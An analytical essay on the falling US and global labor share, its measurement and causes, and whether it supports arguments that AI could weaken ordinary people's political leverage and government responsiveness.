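# Declining labor share and the political responsiveness of democracies

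## The argument that democracies respond to people because they need their work

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets as profits, interest and rent. The US labor share is now the lowest on record, according to Fortune (2026), and S&P Global (2026) put it at about 54% in June 2026, compared with an average of 62.4% in the 1980s. Political scientists have compared what governments do with what voters tell pollsters they want, and many find that policy follows the wishes of the well-off more closely than those of everyone else.

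Researchers mostly study the falling labor share and governments' tilt toward the affluent separately. Some writers on AI offer a way to connect them, arguing that governments serve ordinary people largely because they need those people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could end this need. On that view, both findings might be early signs that institutions are already becoming less dependent on ordinary people and less responsive to them. Whether the findings show this depends on several separate claims, some economic and some political, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

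### How reliance is supposed to keep institutions in line

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence over the world without any AI system seizing power. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, or can at least live with, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep these outcomes acceptable partly by influencing institutions deliberately, through voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions cannot run without people. A state needs workers to produce the income it taxes, soldiers to fight, officials to carry out its orders, and citizens who mostly comply without coercion.

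Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second, implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue from history that states became more inclusive because they depended on citizens for money and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. In a handbook chapter on AI and democracy, the political scientist Boix makes the related point that industrialization helped bring about mass politics and, arguably, representative democracy by changing where people lived and what jobs they held and by raising living standards. As a contrasting case, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

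If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income, so households would have less to spend and their purchases would shape production less. The state would collect more of its revenue from AI profits, and spending on education would no longer increase tax revenue. AI systems would also take over much of policing and soldiering, so the state would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse orders or that protests might grow too large for the police to control. Elections could continue, but the state would risk less by rolling back civil liberties or disregarding voters, and the companies that profit from automation would have more money to shape policy and public opinion. On this argument, losing implicit influence would therefore weaken people's explicit influence too.

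Redistribution may not solve the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their living standards but rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economy then serves people's interests only if the state does, and the state now has less reason to.

The step from reliance to votes seems most open to doubt. A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and retired people can still vote. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a very similar argument, Drago and Laine (2025) treat votes as a separate matter. They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and because they affect who stays in power, through elections or credible threats. AI that replaces labor removes the return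 but leaves the ballot in place, and Drago and Laine accept that a stable, effective democracy could override financial incentives. Their example is Norway, which was a well-run democracy before it found oil, but they doubt that many countries could copy it.

Drago and Laine also concede that incentives are only one reason why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries. The others are the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment and greater wealth, since poor societies could not have afforded much help for the poor. AI would probably add to the wealth. The argument therefore holds only if incentives mattered so much that ideas and wealth could not sustain this better treatment without them. They think the historical record supports this over the long run, though they allow that cultures and institutions are very slow to change.

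### What gives people leverage

Needing people's work is not enough to make a government respond to them. Serfs and slaves did much of the work in their economies but had almost no say in how they were governed. They lacked leverage, the ability to impose consequences on a government or firm for ignoring them.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a formal model of what lobbying, protests, elections and conflict have in common. When a government treats someone badly, that person can leave (exit), complain (voice) or put up with it (loyalty). A much simplified example shows why this matters here. In the example, leaving includes any withdrawal of cooperation.

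Suppose a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a group whose continued cooperation is worth L to the government. If the group can credibly withdraw its cooperation, the government must choose between returning the benefit, which leaves it with L, and keeping the benefit but losing the cooperation, which leaves it with 1. It returns the benefit only if L is greater than 1. If the group cannot withdraw, the government can keep both, for a total of 1 + L, and it will ignore the group's complaints however large L is. A group therefore has leverage only if the government needs its cooperation and the group can withhold it. Serfs lacked leverage because they could not withhold their cooperation, even though it was very valuable.

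In these terms, the argument about AI is mainly a prediction that L will fall. It is much less clear that the labor share measures L. The labor share describes how workers and owners divide the income from production, whereas L depends on what others would lose if the workers stopped working. A small group with a modest share of national income can have a lot of leverage if it works at a bottleneck. When US dockworkers struck in 2024, for example, they demanded a total ban on the automation of gates, cranes and lorries. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, they did not get the ban but won protections against fully automated equipment.

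### Who thinks it has already started

Kulveit and colleagues describe the share of US output that pays for labor as "remarkably stable at around 60%" for over a century, and take this as a sign that the economy still consists mostly of humans producing things for other humans. Recent figures fit poorly with this description, though differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. The paper's argument does not, in any case, require a decline to have begun. Kulveit and colleagues treat the labor share as one traditional measure of human influence over the economy, and propose tracking it alongside AI's share of output, counted separately from labor and capital, and how much unsupervised AI systems spend. For politics, they suggest tracking, among other things, how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

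The "intelligence curse" essays also look mostly to the future. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago wrote that the curse "should begin to take effect" once AI systems better than humans at most economic activity are widely available. In a later series, Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of other states starts to resemble that of resource states. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. By this test the curse has hardly started, at least in the United States, where Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in 2024.

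In April 2025, Drago and Laine thought that AI was starting to reduce the number of junior analysts and cause layoffs. They also write in the series that, while governments are still working out a response, the curse might take forms ranging from a "gradually-falling labor share" to an outright coup. They don't say that the decline economists have already measured is the start of the curse.

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same core argument that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the whole population. He also describes the danger that a small group comes to control policy while everyone else loses economic leverage, and he goes further by writing, "I worry it is already starting to happen."

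The evidence Amodei then gives, however, is about wealth and political ties rather than the labor share. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. AI data centers account for a substantial part of US growth, which ties the government's interests to those of large technology companies. Amodei sees the effects in the companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's support for extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI. He also accepts that AI was probably not yet displacing many workers.

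The rich can gain political influence without workers losing any leverage at work. A billionaire can buy access to ministers even in a country where every factory still depends on its staff. The two are connected because influence over a policy is partly relative, so more influence for some leaves less for others. But evidence that the rich have gained influence is not necessarily evidence that workers have lost leverage.

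Of these writers, only Amodei says the threat to democracy is beginning now. Dorrell discusses it as something that may come with much more capable AI, and quotes a similarly conditional remark from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". The idea that economic and political statistics already show early signs of the threat is mostly an inference one could draw by comparing them with the argument about AI. It still seems worth testing, because if it held up, it would give some contemporary support to an argument that otherwise relies on history and theory.

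### Getting what you want without having influence

Testing this argument requires distinguishing responsiveness from congruence, because "policy follows the affluent" could mean either. Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as public support for it rises. If policies with 20% support pass 10% of the time and policies with 80% support pass 40% of the time, responsiveness is positive and opinion seems to count, even though most popular proposals still fail. Congruence is how often policy matches what a group wants, whether or not the group influenced it.

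Policy can often match what the poor want even when they have no influence over it. Suppose the majority of the rich and the majority of the poor agree on 80 of 100 proposals and disagree on 20, and the government always does what the rich prefer. The poor get what they want on 80 proposals, a congruence of 80%. But if they changed their minds about every proposal, the government would still do the same things, so its responsiveness to the poor, holding the views of the rich constant, is zero.

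Only the 20 disagreements show whose preferences the government follows, so the preference gap, the difference in support for a policy between two groups, is very important in the research. Where the gap is small, it is very hard to tell whom a government is listening to. A group with no influence may still do fairly well in practice while its wishes happen to match those of people who have some, but it may do badly once they diverge.

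Elite capture is a narrower concept than unequal responsiveness. It means that a small group, wealthy or organized, steers public decisions toward its own interest and away from the public's. If the government in the example sides with the rich on the death penalty, it is responding unequally, but no one has become richer at public expense. A tax exemption that large donors lobbied for and everyone else pays for is much closer to capture.

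Decoupling is a lasting fall in how much institutions' behavior depends on what ordinary people want or need. Showing it requires evidence that this dependence has weakened over time, which a study of a single period cannot provide. A government that has ignored its poorer citizens for a hundred years is unresponsive to them, but it has not decoupled from them in that time, because its behavior never depended on what they wanted or needed.

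### The claim as a chain

With these terms, the early-sign claim comes to four links:

1. The labor share is falling.
2. The fall reduces workers' leverage.
3. With less leverage on the workers' side, policy becomes less responsive to them.
4. AI will push the same process further.

The argument requires all four of its claims to be true, so it can be doubtful even if each claim is plausible. If each had a 70% chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance that all are true would be only about 24%. This figure is a rough guide, because the claims are probably not quite independent.

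It also matters which part of the argument is wrong. If the labor share had not fallen, the early-sign claim would fail, but *Gradual Disempowerment* would be unaffected, since AI could suddenly take away workers' leverage even in a country whose labor share had been flat for a century. Much the same would be true if the labor share had fallen for reasons that left employers as dependent on their staff as before. Evidence that governments respond to people regardless of their economic position would weaken both the early-sign claim and *Gradual Disempowerment*, because both assume that responsiveness depends on economic position. Past data can bear on the prediction about AI only to the extent that earlier declines in the labor share and a decline caused by AI work in the same way.

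## How the labor share is measured and how far it has fallen

Economists define the labor share in several ways, and for the same country in the same year their definitions can give anything from just over 50% to about 75%. The size of the fall also depends on the definition. The measures differ because national accounts, the official record of an economy's output and incomes, do not sort all income into pay for work and returns on property.

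### From the national accounts to a labor share

Employees' pay is labor income, and corporate profits, rent and interest are capital income. In US statistics, pay includes wages and salaries, bonuses, commissions, tips, severance payments, some stock options, benefits in kind, and employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, goes through the items that are harder to classify, which together make up a large part of the economy.

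In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, employees receive 54 as pay, the self-employed earn 8, and owners receive 17 as profit, interest and rent. Another 15 covers depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of buildings, machines and software. The remaining 6 goes to the government in production taxes, such as sales taxes, property taxes and import duties. These proportions are close to those of the United States in 2019, when employees' pay was $11.4 trillion out of a GDP of $21.5 trillion.

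The simplest labor share is employees' pay divided by output, or 54%. This treats the self-employed as if they earned nothing by working, which Karabarbounis considers the least satisfactory choice. An Uber driver's takings, for instance, are partly a wage for driving and partly a return on the car, which the driver could have leased to someone else, but the tax authorities see only the total.

One solution is to assume that self-employed income divides between labor and capital in the same proportions as other income. This gives the same result as leaving it out of the calculation, so the labor share becomes 54 out of 92, or 59%. Counting all of it as labor income gives 62%, which is an upper limit because none of it is treated as a return on the car.

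The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees. If their total hours are a tenth of employees' hours, their labor income is 5.4 and the labor share is again about 59%. But if their total hours are 16% of employees' hours, their labor income under this method is 8.6, which exceeds the 8 they earned and implies that their capital made a loss. Karabarbounis prefers to split self-employment income between labor and capital in the same proportions as the rest of the economy's income, partly because many people will accept lower earnings to be their own boss.

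Production taxes go to neither workers nor owners, and Karabarbounis splits them in proportion too. Economists measuring what households can spend may also subtract depreciation, since no one can consume it. That leaves 71, of which employees receive 76%.

| Treatment of the ambiguous items | Calculation | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' pay only | 54/100 | 54% |
| Self-employed income split like the rest | 54/92 | 59% |
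| All self-employed income counted as labor | 62/100 | 62% |
| Self-employed income and production taxes split like the rest | 54/86 | 63% |
| The same, with depreciation removed | 54/71 | 76% |

The rows differ only in how they define the labor share, so comparing a figure from one definition with an older figure from another can create a large apparent fall or hide a real one.

Including housing in output lowers the labor share. Homeowners pay themselves no rent, but statisticians estimate what the rent would be and add it to output as capital income, and almost no one earns a wage from it. Including government raises the labor share, because statisticians record no net profit for government and count only pay and depreciation as its output.

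The labor share also depends on whether software and research count as output. Imagine that workers earn 60 in a year, during which they make goods worth 95 for sale and write software worth 5 for their employers' own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, output is 95 and the labor share is 63%. If they treat it as an investment, output is 100, the extra 5 belongs to the companies' owners, and the labor share is 60%. US statisticians treat it as an investment. As companies put more of their effort into software, this choice alone lowers the measured labor share.

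### The US record

The most commonly reported measure of the labor share in the news comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information. The share fell by just over 2 percentage points in those four decades and has fallen by almost 11 since 2000.

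The fall since then has been uneven. Garga and Olivei's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Boston Fed, 2026) describes a sharp drop from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a fairly stable decade after the Great Recession, and a new decline since the pandemic. The New York Fed measured this latest decline at 1.6 points in data through 2025.

The most recent figures need care because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised them. It first put the labor share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, the figure S&P Global used, and later at 53.7%. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave the figure for the next quarter. At the end of September, government statisticians updated the national accounts back to 2021. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, then put the third quarter at 53.0%,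 the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The labor share fell, although the reported figure rose from 52.8% to 53.0%. The revised indexes of labor costs and prices in the same release imply about 54.0% for the first quarter and 53.4% for the second. A week later, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr still cited the older 52.8% in a speech, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The Bureau plans to revise the third-quarter figure again on December 8.

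The labor share can fall while pay rises. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* calculates the growth of the labor share as roughly the growth of hourly pay, minus inflation, minus the growth of output per hour. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the businesses that the Bureau covers rose by 4.5%, the prices of what they produced rose by 4.1%, and output per hour rose by 2.1%. By this formula, the labor share fell by about 1.7%, or roughly 0.9 of a percentage point on a share near 54%. But hourly pay rose by 1.0% relative to consumer prices, so an hour's work bought slightly more than a year earlier.

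The Bureau's series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Journalists often mistakenly describe the series as labor's share of GDP, as Popular Information does, or of national income, as in the headline on Phillips's article.

Across the whole economy, employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the sum of all incomes from production and in principle equals GDP. This share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Briefly, and 2026 may be the first year it is below half since records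 began in 1929.

This ratio corresponds to the first row of the table above. It is lower than the Bureau's figure partly because it counts no self-employment income as pay and includes housing in the total. Including government raises it, so the two series are only a few points apart. Half is also not a meaningful threshold. If self-employment income and production taxes still make up about 14% of the total, as they did in 2019, dividing them between labor and capital in the same proportion as the rest would raise the labor share from 49.6% to about 58%.

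To see how much the definition affects the trend, Karabarbounis calculated six versions of the US labor share for 1929 to 2022. All six fell after the Second World War and after 1996.

| Version of the US labor share | Trend, 1946–2022 (points) | Trend per decade, 1996–2022 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole economy, self-employed income split like the rest | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, self-employed paid like employees | −9.3 | −2.3 |
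| Without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Without government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| With an estimated return on government property | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

The last column amounts to a fall of roughly 5 to 9 points from 1996 to 2022. The Bureau's method is closest to the second row, which shows the largest postwar decline of the six. People who know only the headline series will therefore tend to think the long-run fall is larger than most other definitions show.

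The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. If self-employed income is divided between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income, the labor share was only 1.0 point lower in 2022 than in 1929, but 9.1 points lower than in 1946, because it rose steeply between 1929 and 1946. The small change since 1929 partly explains how Kulveit and colleagues could call the US labor share remarkably stable for over a century. But the share was not stable within that period, and it has fallen on every definition over the last quarter of a century.

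The economy's shift from factories to services does not explain the decline either, because the labor share fell within most industries. Karabarbounis compared average labor shares in 20 US industries between 1987–2003 and 2005–2021 and found declines in 16. The share fell by almost 12 percentage points in manufacturing, by 14 or more in wholesale trade, and by 5 in health care, where labor receives about 90% of income. It rose only in farming, utilities, arts and entertainment, and a group of miscellaneous services. Movement of activity from industries with high labor shares to industries with low ones explains practically none of the overall decline.

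### Other countries

Karabarbounis finds that the labor share also fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Japan, Germany, France, Mexico and South Korea. It rose in the other three, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. The decline shows no obvious relation to a country's region, level of development, or initial labor share.

Data for a larger group of countries are available only for recent decades. In the 27 countries with figures going back to 1980, the median fall in the labor share by 2019 was 6.7 points. In the 57 countries with figures from 1995, which account for 85% of world GDP, the median fall was 2.5 points. In a quarter of these 57 countries, the labor share rose by about 1 point or more. The figures stop before the pandemic, so they do not show whether the latest US decline also occurred in other countries.

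The exceptions help test the wider argument that a falling labor share makes governments less responsive. If that argument is right, the United Kingdom should have avoided this cause of declining responsiveness. Russia's labor share rose over a period that included a turn toward authoritarian rule, which shows that a government can become less accountable without a fall in the labor share, but not that such a fall would be harmless.

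### How much of the fall is real

The new lows in the US series attracted a lot of attention in mid-2026. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* was typical of the coverage and reported that more of the economy's gains were going to corporations and investors. Long (2026) called such conclusions vastly misleading in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, a post for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

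Long first argues that income not paid as wages does not necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%. Rental income, which includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, grew by 92%, production taxes by 87%, and transfers such as corporate donations and unpaid consumer debts by 125%. The Tax Foundation likewise warns against assuming that all income other than employees' pay goes to capital.

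This is correct but incomplete, because an item's effect on the wage share depends on its size as well as its growth rate. After-tax corporate profits grew by 113% over the same years. In 2019, profits before tax were over 11% of GDP, compared with about 7% for production taxes, 3% for rental income and less than 1% for business transfers. Given these sizes, the faster growth of profits reduced the wage share by very roughly twice as much as the other three items combined. Homeowners' notional rent cannot explain any of the fall in the Bureau's series, which excludes it.

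Long also argues that shareholders have not received most of the extra profit. Dividends and interest payments together grew 52%, more slowly than wages, while the earnings that companies kept grew 168%. Companies use these earnings for investment and research, which Long considers exactly what the country needs.

But retained earnings still belong to the shareholders. Karabarbounis had already rejected a similar argument that investment should not count as income at all. In his example, companies produce 100, pay workers 60, distribute 20 as dividends and invest 20. If investment does not count, the labor share is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the companies instead distribute 30 and invest 10, the labor share drops to 60 out of 90, or 67%, although the workers do the same work for the same money. A measure that changes with dividend policy is a poor guide to what workers earn from production,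 and the invested money will bring the companies' owners returns later.

Long is more convincing in arguing that the labor share does not fully measure whether workers are benefiting, since workers can own houses and shares, and a chief executive's salary counts as labor income. Bernstein, on the other side of the debate, similarly notes that the labor share could rise only because the highest earners did better, while low-paid workers fell behind.

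Depreciation is a more technical reason for doubt. If depreciation rises from 15 to 18 in the economy with an output of 100, and employees and owners divide what remains in the same proportions as before, pay falls from 54 to 51.7. The simple labor share falls by 2.3 points, but the share net of depreciation stays at 76%. Something like this has been happening, because companies have shifted toward computers and software, which lose value faster than buildings.

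Karabarbounis prefers the gross share, which includes depreciation, for studying production, because replacing worn-out equipment uses up resources. Statisticians also have to estimate depreciation, so net figures contain larger errors. The net share is closer to how workers and owners divide what they can spend, but the gross share seems somewhat more relevant to the argument about AI, which concerns how much production relies on people.

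Karabarbounis also doubts that measurement quirks can explain a decline in so many countries, because it would be odd if most of them had gone through the same changes in housing, government and the mix of industries. This argument is persuasive for housing and government but less so for software and research, because statisticians in many countries follow common international standards, and a shared rule could lower the measured labor share in all of them at once. Karabarbounis responds that it is correct to count software as capital because it brings its owners future income.

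The best-documented correction is for business owners who report their own pay as profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) studies US "pass-through" firms, which don't pay corporate tax on their profits because the owners pay personal income tax on them instead. An owner who works in such a firm can often lower the tax bill by taking less salary and more profit. The law requires owners who work in their firms to take a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics describes this as a loose idea that owners tend to interpret in their own favor.

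Pass-through firms became much more common after a tax reform in 1986. When Smith and colleagues reassigned business activity to the legal form it would have had before the reform, about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 disappeared. One reason is that some owners' pay is now labeled as profit. Another is that many labor-intensive firms now operate outside the corporate sector, which lowers the average labor share of the remaining corporations.

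This third of the decline should not count as a loss of leverage. A dentist who owns a practice and starts taking her earnings as profit does the same work as before, and her patients need her just as much. However, Bernstein, who accepts the estimate, points out that pass-through income goes mostly to people at the top of the income distribution. Adding it back raises the labor share, but most of the added income belongs to well-off owners rather than ordinary workers.

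Bernstein considers the rest of the decline real. He thinks it is significant that the labor share has kept falling while unemployment was low, when workers can usually push for higher pay. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr also said a downward trend remains after adjusting for changes in how statisticians assign income.

The one-third estimate covers corporations and ends in 2017, so it does not show how much of the fall since the pandemic is relabeled pay. According to Bernstein, most of the missing labor income was in a few skilled services, chiefly professional services, finance and health care. The Boston Fed analysis finds the recent decline across many industries and under different measures and definitions, so tax planning by owners in those few fields is unlikely to explain most of it.

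## Why the labor share falls, and what each cause means for workers

The labor share can fall because machines become cheaper or more capable, because firms charge prices further above their costs, or because workers lose bargaining power. Economists have found evidence for all of these causes, and for trade and tax cuts. Which causes are responsible matters for the argument about AI, because only some of them make employers less dependent on workers.

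### Cheaper capital

Computers and other equipment have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that firms responded by replacing so much labor with capital that the owners' share of income rose.

Whether cheaper capital has this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily production can replace labor with capital when their relative cost changes. When firms acquire more capital per worker, capital becomes less scarce, so each unit of it earns less relative to an hour of work. Owners have more units but earn less on each. In the standard model with a constant σ and competitive markets, the net result is

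capital share / labor share = c × (capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

where c depends only on technology.

If the labor share starts at 60%, the ratio on the left is 0.67. The effect of doubling capital per worker then depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, the return on a unit of capital relative to wages falls to a quarter of its old level. Owners have twice as many units, so the ratio halves to 0.33 and the labor share rises to 75%. If σ is 1, the relative return halves, which cancels the doubling, and the labor share stays at 60%. If σ is 1.5, the relative return falls only to 63% of its old level, so the ratio rises to 0.84 and the labor share drops to about 54%. Cheaper capital therefore lowers the labor share only if σ is above 1.

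Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ by comparing countries. The labor share fell more where the price of investment goods fell faster, which gave them a σ of about 1.25. The worldwide price of investment goods has fallen by about 25% since 1975, and at that σ, the drop explains roughly half of a 5-point fall in the labor share of the world's corporations. The result barely changed when they allowed for rising markups or changes in workers' skills.

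Most other estimates of σ are below 1, however, as they acknowledge. A firm's annual cost of using a machine depends on interest rates as well as the machine's price, but their comparison used only the price. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, corrected for this by adding a term for consumption growth, which moves with interest rates in standard growth theory, and obtained an average σ estimate of 0.973.

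These two values of σ imply opposite effects of cheaper capital on the labor share. If the cost of using capital falls by 25% in an economy with a labor share of 60%, the labor share falls by 3 points when σ is 1.25 and rises by 0.3 points when σ is 0.973. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022), a review of the research, also notes that investment goods became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labor share was stable. Cheaper capital alone therefore seems a weak explanation for the decline.

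Automation explains the decline better if machines replace some workers and help others. According to IZA World of Labor's *Understanding the global decline in the labor income share*, skilled workers' share of US income has risen since the early 1980s, so the whole decline came from the share going to unskilled workers. Some of that shift must reflect the growing number of people with degrees. Still, an economy could come to depend less on machine operators and more on engineers with little change in the overall labor share.

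### Automation of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe a kind of technical change that lowers the labor share whatever the value of σ. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Suppose firms spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labor share is 60%. If new machines take over six of those 60 tasks, the labor share falls to 54%. If six new tasks that people do better than machines then replace six old machine tasks, it returns to 60%.

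On this account, the labor share was stable for so long because new work appeared about as fast as machines took over old work. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Automation also lowers costs, which raises output and therefore demand for the work people still do. Workers do worst when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, because such machines displace just as many workers as much cheaper ones would but raise output only a little.

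Using US data, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that in the three decades before their study, machines displaced people faster than in earlier decades and new tasks appeared more slowly. Because they cannot observe tasks directly, they attribute to changes in tasks the part of each industry's change in labor share that ordinary substitution cannot explain. A weaker union or a higher markup could therefore be mistaken for automation, though they check their estimates against separate measures of automation across industries.

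Studies of robots give more direct evidence. French firms that adopted robots raised output and employment but paid a smaller share of revenue to workers, according to research that Grossman and Oberfield review. In Germany, areas more exposed to robots did not lose jobs overall, but their labor share fell relative to other areas.

Extending such comparisons to the whole economy is much harder. Autor and Salomons compared industries with faster and slower productivity growth in 19 countries and concluded that automation had lowered the labor share by about 7 points between 1970 and 2007. Grossman and Oberfield object that all industries hire from the same labor market. Suppose a technology lets each worker produce more, and capital cannot easily replace labor. An industry that gets the technology needs fewer workers for the same output, so its labor share falls relative to other industries.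 But higher productivity eventually raises wages everywhere, which pushes the labor share back up, and a comparison between industries cannot detect a change that affects them all. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that this kind of technical progress would produce almost exactly the pattern Autor and Salomons found, even though it leaves the overall labor share unchanged in the long run. The same doubt applies to the studies of robots.

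### Markups and dominant firms

A firm's markup is the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. For a firm that maximizes profit,

labor share = labor's output elasticity / markup

where the output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor. If that is 0.66 and the markup is 1.1, the labor share is 60%. If the markup rises to 1.2, the labor share falls to 55%. The firm uses the same technology and needs as much labor per unit as before, but customers pay more relative to costs and the owners keep the difference.

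The best-known evidence comes from Barkai, who estimated what US companies' capital had to earn to cover interest and depreciation. As Grossman and Oberfield report, Barkai found that this cost had also fallen as a share of output, by 22% between 1984 and 2014, while pure profit had risen by 13.5 percentage points. That implies that the average markup rose from 2% to 19%. If Barkai's estimates are right, they count against cheaper capital and automation as the main causes, since both should raise the ordinary return to capital as well as the total going to owners.

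But the calculation depends heavily on interest rates, which were unusually high in the early 1980s. For the years before rates jumped, the same method gives a higher profit share than today's, which does not fit with steadily growing market power. Statisticians may also undercount the software, designs and know-how that companies own, and some of what looks like pure profit could be a return on these.

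De Loecker and colleagues estimated markups from company accounts instead and found that they rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, with nearly all of the rise among the firms with the highest markups. This rise seems too large, because the formula implies that, with an unchanged output elasticity, the labor share would have fallen from 60% to about 45%, far more than it did. Other researchers get much smaller increases when they count marketing and management as variable costs, or when they weight firms by costs rather than sales.

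The labor share can also fall without any firm changing what it pays. Suppose ordinary firms have a labor share of 65% and a few "superstar" firms have one of 45%. If the superstars grow from a quarter of total output to half, the overall labor share falls from 60% to 55%. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found something like this in the United States, where the labor share fell more in industries that became more concentrated. Kehrig and Vincent found that the labor share of the median U.S. manufacturing plant rose between 1967 and 2012. The sector's overall decline came from plants whose labor share was below average and fell further as they grew.

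*Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) points out that the superstar explanation assumes large firms have low labor shares because they have market power. They might instead use more capital-intensive methods that are profitable only at a large scale. The industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth and more patents, which suggests that the firms that gained market share were often better at what they did. Grossman and Oberfield think technology and market power may well both be responsible for the falling labor share.

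### Trade

Imports can lower the labor share in a rich country if firms move their most labor-intensive work abroad. Elsby and colleagues found that the labor share fell more in US industries where competition from imports grew more between 1993 and 2010. Vom Lehn found a similar result using China's exports to other rich countries, which US conditions are less likely to have influenced. But Autor, Dorn and colleagues did not find that the labor share fell more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese imports.

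Trade also doesn't easily explain a worldwide fall. In the simplest theory, a country with plenty of workers specializes in goods that take a lot of labor to make, so trade should raise its labor share. Yet the labor share fell in China, India and Mexico too, as Karabarbounis and Neiman point out. IZA World of Labor compares seven countries before and after they opened to trade and finds that the decline had already begun in most of them. Trade may have mattered more through bargaining, because an owner who can credibly threaten to move a factory can hold down pay without moving it.

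### Bargaining power and government policy

Many jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent, and its size depends partly on how hard workers can bargain. Union membership among US private-sector workers fell from about a third at its peak in the 1950s to 6% by 2019. Grossman and Oberfield report that Stansbury and Summers found a higher labor share in the states and industries where workers receive larger rents.

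Such correlations do not show the direction of causation. Farber and colleagues came closer to testing it by using two federal decisions that increased union membership in some states more than in others. Congress legalized union organizing in 1935, and from 1942 a wartime board promoted unions at firms with defense contracts. The labor share was higher where these decisions raised membership.

The evidence for recent decades is weaker. IZA World of Labor attributes about 12% of the fall in US manufacturing's labor share between 1997 and 2006 to declining union coverage, and Elsby and colleagues found little relationship between unionization and labor shares across industries. These results may understate the effect of union decline, because it can also lower pay at non-union firms, which often match union contracts or raise pay to keep a union out.

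If a union sets the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ, a higher wage raises the labor share only when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, the firm replaces so many workers that the labor share falls. Cheaper capital can explain the decline only if σ is above 1, so in their simplest forms, the weaker-union and cheaper-capital explanations cannot both be right. Automation and weaker bargaining power are more compatible. In the model of *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), automation explains the US ratio of capital to output, which weaker labor institutions alone cannot, but it cannot explain the changes in the labor market.

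Governments can also shift income toward owners through taxes. Firms deduct wages before they calculate taxable profit, so a corporate tax falls mainly on capital. Cutting it helps capital-intensive firms take business from firms that rely more on labor. Kaymak and Schott (2023), in *Corporate Tax Cuts and the Decline of the Manufacturing Labor Share*, compared rich countries between 1981 and 2007, when corporate tax rates fell by 19 percentage points on average. The labor share fell more where the cuts were deeper. Kaymak and Schott associate the cuts with 31% to 60% of the decline in manufacturing and 26% to 30% of the decline in the whole economy, depending on the method. Governments that cut these taxes may also have adopted other pro-business policies, which could explain some of the effect.

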